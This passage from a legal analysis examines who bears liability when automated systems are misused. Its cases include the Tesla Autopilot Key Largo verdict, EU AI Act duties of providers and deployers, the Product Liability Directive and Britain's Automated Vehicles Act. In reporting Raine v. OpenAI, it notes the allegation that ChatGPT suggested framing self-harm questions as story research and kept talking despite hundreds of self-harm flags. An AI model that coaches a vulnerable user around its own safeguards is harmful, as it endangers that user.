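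Tesla also argues that a geofence made little sense for Autopilot, which followed lane markings with cameras and did not depend on maps. But the car already treated Card Sound Road differently from a highway by limiting cruise control to 45 mph. In its motion, Tesla describes the road as one it had flagged for reduced speed. This supports the plaintiffs' central point that Tesla knew Autopilot's limits and could have enforced them. Software that can cap the speed on an unsuitable road can presumably also block automated steering there, though Tesla might have had to make its road data more reliable first.

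The jury had to weigh the drawbacks of a geofence. Tesla argues that it would have taken a safety feature away from careful drivers and limited the roads on which the company could collect data. There is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so careful drivers may have lost little safety. Collecting less data would have hindered Tesla's development programme, but a jury might reasonably give that less weight than the safety of people beside the road.

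Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. With a geofence, McGee would have had to steer, but he could still have sped, taken a call and dropped his phone. Tesla points out that he had driven to this stop sign dozens of times and had always had to brake for it himself. In the last 20 seconds before the crash, the car detected his hands on the wheel while his foot was on the accelerator. Tesla concludes that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

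The plaintiffs answer that Autopilot changed what McGee was willing to do. A driver steering unaided has good reason to worry about drifting out of the lane if he bends down to the floor, but Autopilot kept McGee's car in its lane. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people use automation and an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought McGee had become complacent because he expected the car to make up for his lapses. She conceded that it would be speculative to say he wouldn't have used his phone without Autopilot. But McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, which gives her account some support.

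Tougher lockouts might have made more difference than a geofence. Cummings thought the one-week suspension Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because a driver with McGee's record would probably have been suspended that day. This theory has the same gap as the geofence theory, since a suspended driver can also drop a phone, but it has better evidence of what Tesla knew about this driver.

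The plaintiffs' third design theory was that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. Tesla has a better case against this theory. It says that automatic emergency braking in 2019 was designed to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. The Tahoe was off the road and side-on to the car. Tesla also says that the software that detected the Tahoe was only collecting data for future features and could not control the brakes, and that the plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car that would have stopped.

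Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if the evidence fails to support even one of the theories on which the judge instructed the jury. On that view, the plaintiffs could lose the verdict even if the appeals court accepted their argument about the wrong road.

Tesla also objects to evidence that it says inflamed the jury, including Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving and reports of other crashes. The most damaging evidence may have been that Tesla had denied having certain records from the crash, which a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered. Cummings has said she thinks this led to the punitive damages. Tesla replies that Bloom had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

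### The fight over $200 million

The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the degree of fault required to that for criminal manslaughter. Before the trial, Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and increase its profit, according to Fortune (2025).

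A Florida appeals court had taken a different view of similar evidence in *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case about the Delray Beach crash, when it refused to let the driver's family seek punitive damages. The court found evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met every industry and regulatory standard, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which has filed a brief supporting Tesla. The foundation argues that a carmaker should not have to pay punitive damages if it follows industry standards, tries to reduce risks and is less to blame than the driver.

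The federal court has to apply Florida law, so *Banner* is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs. They can try to distinguish the cases by pointing to McGee's 23 strikeouts, which show that Tesla had a record of one driver's repeated misuse and kept letting him use Autopilot again. But both crashes happened in the spring of 2019, and in both, the driver was using Autopilot where Tesla's manual advised against it.

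Tesla also disputes the size of the $200 million punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The award is about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but 4.7 times Tesla's share of them. Tesla argues that the cap should be calculated from its share, and that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no greater than the compensatory damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

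If the finding of liability survives, the possible results include these, in millions of dollars:

| Result | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |

Tesla also wants the full compensatory damages cut from $129 million to $69 million, partly because the jury awarded $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for. Its 33% share would then be about $22.8 million.

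### Cases Tesla won, and a crash in Texas

Tesla had won earlier Autopilot trials by blaming the driver. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who said her Model S had swerved into a kerb while Autopilot was on. Tesla pointed out that she had used it on a city street, against the advice in the manual. The jury evidently faulted Hsu for using Autopilot on that road, while the Key Largo jury may have faulted Tesla as well as the driver for where it was used.

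In October 2023 a jury in Riverside, California, decided for Tesla in a case about a Model 3 that left a highway and hit a tree. The driver, who died, had been drinking, and Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, which has little bearing on geofencing because geofencing is a question of design.

A few trials can't show how juries usually treat misuse, because Tesla chooses which cases to settle. Just before trial, it settled with the family of the driver who died in Mountain View in 2018.

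In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The victims in Texas and Key Largo were both bystanders, and both drivers had a foot on the accelerator. But in Key Largo, McGee pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way and Autopilot kept steering, so he had overridden only part of the system. The override defence should be stronger in Texas, because the driver pressed the accelerator all the way. A plaintiff there might do better to argue that the car should limit its power when a driver floors the accelerator towards a wall. Some cars, including Teslas, have features meant to do this in some situations.

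The NTSB's finding would not decide a civil case. Federal law bars plaintiffs and defendants from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use much of the factual material its investigators collect.

### Drivers in the criminal courts

A criminal court doesn't divide blame by percentage. If a driver's conduct in a fatal crash meets the definition of a crime, the carmaker's share in causing the death is generally no defence, although it may lead to a lighter sentence.

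A person using a Level 2 system is still the driver. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles on Autopilot, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter. It was probably the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a widely sold partial-automation system. He pleaded no contest, and a judge sentenced him to probation in 2023.

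The case against the driver in the 2024 Philadelphia crash is more conventional, even though BlueCruise was steering hands-free on an approved road. Prosecutors charged her with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, which carries at least three years in prison in Pennsylvania. They have to prove that she was unlawfully impaired and that this caused the deaths, but not that she misused BlueCruise. Ford's decision to leave hands-free mode available in the work zone would not excuse drunk driving.

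Companies have fared better than operators. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, was looking away from the road. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Uber had designed the test programme and decided how to monitor its operators, but proving that a company was criminally reckless is harder than proving that one person looked away.

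### Breach of terms as a defence for chatbots

Chatbot makers make an argument similar to Tesla's when they say a user broke the rules. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had encouraged him.

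OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the suit in November 2025, it pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse or unauthorised use of the product. It relied on several of its terms:

- Users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent.
- Users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- Users may not bypass its safeguards.
- Users should not rely on its output as their only source of truth.

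OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested presenting such questions as research for a story. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that OpenAI never ended the conversations. If the family can prove this, the flags could serve, like McGee's strikeouts, as evidence that the company had a record of the danger and let the use continue.

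OpenAI could treat its terms of use as a contract that limits its liability. But California doesn't let a maker disclaim strict liability for injuries from a defective product, and a minor can usually cancel a contract. If the minor has died, the heirs can cancel it.

OpenAI could also use the terms as evidence of misuse. Under California law, misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, it can only reduce the damages through comparative fault. A company that bans a particular use has evidently foreseen it, so OpenAI's ban on self-harm makes it harder for the company to argue that conversations about self-harm were unforeseeable. Tesla has the same problem because its manual warned against using Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo.

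California's tests for defective design also favour plaintiffs, who can win under either the consumer expectations test or a version of the risk-utility test. Under the risk-utility test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Causation may be the family's main difficulty, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions, as an independent act that ends others' responsibility.

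Seven more suits against OpenAI, filed in California in November 2025, concern suicides or mental-health crises that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. In such cases, a court may first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. The suit was brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using the company's app. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or how to divide the fault.

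Warnings helped OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had quickly realised that the story was false. The judge treated the warnings as evidence of what a reasonable reader would believe. That reasoning helps OpenAI much less when the user is a distressed teenager and the alleged harm comes from the conversation itself.

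## Statutory duties of providers, deployers and users

A statute can assign duties before anyone gets hurt, whereas courts divide fault afterwards. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to those who make AI systems and those who use them at work. The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a product injures someone, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for how an automated vehicle drives.

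### What the provider must do about misuse

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and others because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. In both cases, the classification depends on the intended purpose the provider declared.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the current wording. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, so it can't substitute a warning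 for a feasible design change. It must also add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The article is unclear about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. One clause ties the provider's countermeasures only to the risks of intended use, which on its own would let a provider study misuse and do nothing about it. But a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole list, which includes misuse, and this reading makes more sense of the article. Separately, the provider has to address only risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

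Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose and accuracy. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer should therefore be able to learn from the instructions roughly which conditions the testing covered.

These articles don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves both to their own safety legislation.

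### What the deployer must do

Article 26 makes the provider's instructions binding on deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows them. It must also:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose;
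- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them.

If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use may be dangerous, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives instructions for use more force than an American medical device label has. A European clinic would apparently breach it by using a high-risk diagnostic system on patients whom the system's instructions exclude, whereas American doctors may use a device off-label.

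But the duty has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes, because they are not deployers, and it covers only high-risk systems. A company that ignores the instructions for an ordinary chatbot doesn't breach Article 26, though it may breach its contract.

### When someone else becomes the provider

The second gap would make it easy to avoid the rules by buying an ordinary system and using it for something risky. Article 25 is meant to prevent this. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

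- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

These cases leave out someone who uses a high-risk system, unaltered, for a different high-risk purpose. For example, a bank might use a credit-scoring tool to rank job applicants. The third case covers only systems that were not high-risk before, and the second seems to require a change to the system itself. The bank would breach Article 26 by ignoring the instructions, but it might not become the provider, in which case nobody would have to show that the tool works for hiring.

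When Article 25 does apply, the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". It is still responsible for the same product in other customers' hands. It must also cooperate with the new provider, and amendments passed in July 2026 specify what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails;
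- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

An original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception is badly drafted because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's status. Under a literal reading, a provider that had forbidden high-risk use would remain a provider of the altered system, while one that had allowed it would not. The legislature can hardly have intended that. A court would probably limit the exception to the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, since it goes on to mention only those.

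### When the rules apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for regulated products. The dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* include these:

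| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions and the original list of banned practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

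Articles 9, 13, 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. They were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers could use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the first of these standards, on quality management, had just appeared and that the rest were still in development.

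Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that eligibility depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. This approach suits a machine that stays the same for years better than a chatbot whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months.

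### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose that in January 2028 an employer pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank the applicants. The chatbot's terms forbid using it for recruitment.

Using AI to rank job applicants is almost certainly high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, and ranking applicants by how well they would do a job very likely counts as profiling.

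It is less clear whether the chatbot was high-risk when the provider sold it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as useful for almost everything will be treated as intending high-risk uses unless it consistently excludes them. A ban in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the banned use. If the chatbot's website shows a manager using it to draw up a shortlist, the provider may have had all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the employer would be an ordinary deployer.

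DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose providers mention recruitment and human resources in their marketing, and that the draft may be hard for them to comply with. Some existing policies would also be hard to classify. For example, Anthropic allows Claude to be used in hiring decisions if a qualified person reviews its recommendations, which looks more like a conditional permission than an exclusion.

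The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

If the provider consistently excluded recruitment in all its materials, the chatbot was not high-risk, and the employer becomes its provider only if it has modified the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely count as such a modification.

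The definitions support a narrower reading. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, and an employer doesn't change the provider's documents by typing a request. The Act also has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for use that departs from the intended purpose. But if the employer's ranking is only misuse, nobody has high-risk duties for it, which would defeat much of the point of Article 25. Schnurr's reading fits the Act's aims better, especially if the employer has set up a recruitment tool with its own instructions for staff, but it is harder to apply to one manager who types one request. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much an employer has to do.

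The possible outcomes are very different:

| How the law treats the facts | Chatbot provider's duties | Employer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's materials promoted recruitment or left it open | All the duties of a high-risk provider | Those of a deployer |
| Provider excluded recruitment; employer changed the purpose | None to cooperate with the employer | Those of a provider and a deployer |
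| Provider excluded recruitment; employer only misused the chatbot | None under the high-risk rules | None under the high-risk rules |

In the second case, the employer would have to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, write technical documentation, assess whether the system complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. As a deployer, it would also have to tell applicants that it is using the system. The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the limit is lower for small companies.

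The employer could test the chatbot on past applications, but it couldn't document how another company had trained the model, and the chatbot's provider would not have to help. In practice, the employer would have to stop using the chatbot or buy a system made for recruitment.

Another paragraph of Article 25 might still entitle the employer to help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement on information and assistance with anyone who supplies an AI system, model or component "used or integrated" in it. The exception for providers that forbid high-risk use does not mention this paragraph. But the chatbot is the whole system rather than a part of one, and its provider has little reason to sign an agreement about a use it prohibits.

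Different regulators could also disagree about the same facts. The recitals to the 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive power, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise most other deployers. The AI Office might therefore decide whether the chatbot company had really excluded recruitment, while a national authority decided whether the employer had become a provider.

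The employer already has other legal duties in all three cases. EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and discrimination law applies to hiring whatever tool the employer uses. A rejected applicant could seek compensation under these laws, but not under the AI Act, which gives people no right to damages.

### The new Product Liability Directive

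Directive 2024/2853 provides for damages, but not for everyone an AI system harms. EU countries have to put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

The directive covers all movable goods, along with electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files. It also expressly covers software, whether in a device or in the cloud, so AI systems count as products. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Information as such is not a product either, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a fault in the software or just wrong information.

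Under the directive, people can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the rejected job applicant cannot claim under it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and its ability to keep learning. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A carmaker would struggle to argue that inattention is an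 unreasonable misuse of driver assistance, because researchers have documented it so well.

The injured person generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that failed to address foreseeable misuse could therefore face both a fine and a stronger claim for damages.

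The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida law. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party helped cause the damage, though a court may reduce it if the victim was at fault. In the Key Largo case, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. In a similar case in the EU, an injured bystander could claim the whole loss from the maker of a defective car, which would then have to try to recover some of it from the driver. Contract terms, including a use policy, can't exclude or limit this liability to the victim, although the product's instructions still count in deciding whether it was defective.

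A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. The safety rules for that kind of product set the threshold for a substantial modification. If they set none, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A firm that retrained a warehouse robot to work among shoppers would probably count as a manufacturer. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification had not affected.

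By contrast, an original manufacturer that controls its own updates remains liable for defects that those updates introduce, and for defects it leaves by failing to supply updates needed for safety. According to the recitals, a substantial modification made through an update also counts as putting the product on the market at that moment, so some cars sold before December 2026 could come under the new rules if a later update substantially modifies them.

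### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving away from the person in the driver's seat, but only in vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road or the vehicle in order to intervene immediately. The authorisation covers particular features and specifies where and in what circumstances they can drive, which makes it similar to an operational design domain (ODD) with legal force.

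Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. The entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. If it doesn't, the regulator can order changes, fine the entity, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime.

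Some authorised features need a person on board who can take over. While such a feature is engaged, that person is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator deals with the entity, and the user commits no offence. The immunity does not cover duties unrelated to the driving, such as having insurance, and the user must still be fit to drive.

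The vehicle can end the immunity by issuing a transition demand. It must give the user enough time to get ready, and keep driving safely and legally until that time runs out. The user is then legally responsible again, even if they haven't touched the controls. The vehicle must still be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, for example by stopping, but a user who slept through the demand could be prosecuted for what happened next.

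Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so injured people don't have to wait until blame is settled. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the vehicle drive itself when this was not appropriate.

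None of this helps the driver of a Level 2 car, which needs constant supervision and so fails the self-driving test by definition. The person behind the wheel remains the driver and can be prosecuted for how the car drives. This applies to Ford's BlueCruise, which British drivers have been able to use hands-free on approved motorways since 2023. Two cars that feel much the same on a motorway could therefore place very different legal duties on the people behind the wheel. To reduce confusion, the 2024 Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could lead people to think it can drive itself.

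The government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, after consulting on the detailed regulations. In June 2025 it brought forward permits for small pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services to spring 2026. Until the full scheme is running, private drivers can't rely on the immunity.

### Who is best placed to prevent misuse?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to take precautions and lowers the total cost of accidents and their prevention. Lawyers who write about the AI Act use similar principles. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says Article 25 makes accountability follow control, and Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases duties partly on control, foreseeability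 and benefit.

The argument for holding the maker liable for misuse is strongest when the maker can block that misuse once for everybody. Ford can keep hands-free driving off unsuitable roads with one map, whereas a warning works only if every driver heeds it on every trip. The maker also receives reports from many users and knows the system's limits better than any of them. If it doesn't pay for the harm misuse causes, it has a financial reason to advertise the system for a wide range of uses and mention the restrictions only in the manual.

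The same argument applies to the employer in the recruitment example. Only the employer knows whether a person will review the rankings before rejecting anyone, and it can avoid the risk entirely by not using the chatbot.

Providers of general-purpose models rightly point out that they can't foresee every use, but the law requires them to consider only reasonably foreseeable ones. Annex III is a published list that includes recruitment, so no large chatbot company could plausibly claim that it didn't foresee CV ranking. A stronger objection is that foreseeing a use doesn't make it preventable. A provider that had to produce test evidence for every high-risk use of a chatbot might face a nearly endless task, and might respond by blocking whole subjects, including harmless questions about them.

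Schnurr warns of a related problem for suppliers of general tools. If they all had to meet demands for information from high-risk providers, the high-risk rules could end up applying to everyone, and some suppliers might refuse to sell for uses such as medicine. The operator of a search engine that an AI agent consults may not know that the engine has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr's paper had support from members of the think tank CERRE, including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties, but the search-engine example is a real difficulty.

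The ban that took effect on December 2, 2026 is one answer to the objection, because it specifies the misuse. A provider may not market a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent this. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The recitals mention refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, and a clause in the terms alone would hardly be enough. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

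This approach suits harms that are visible in the output. A filter can often detect an intimate image, but a ranked list of candidates doesn't show whether a recruiter will read the CVs. For hiring, it makes more sense to put the main duty on the employer and require the provider to disclose what it knows about the model's limits.

The AI Act is unlikely to produce that combination here. If the provider has left recruitment open, the draft guidelines put the main duty on the provider and treat the employer only as a deployer. If the provider has clearly ruled recruitment out, the main duty may pass to the employer, but the exception in Article 25 exempts the provider from sharing what it knows. That exception is fair to a provider that enforces its ban, but too generous to one that knows many customers ignore the ban and keeps taking their money. CERRE (2025) suggests giving one party the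 main responsibility before a system goes on sale, then sharing accountability once unforeseen harms appear. Under such a rule, a provider that learned of widespread misuse would have to act on it, even if it had forbidden that use from the start.
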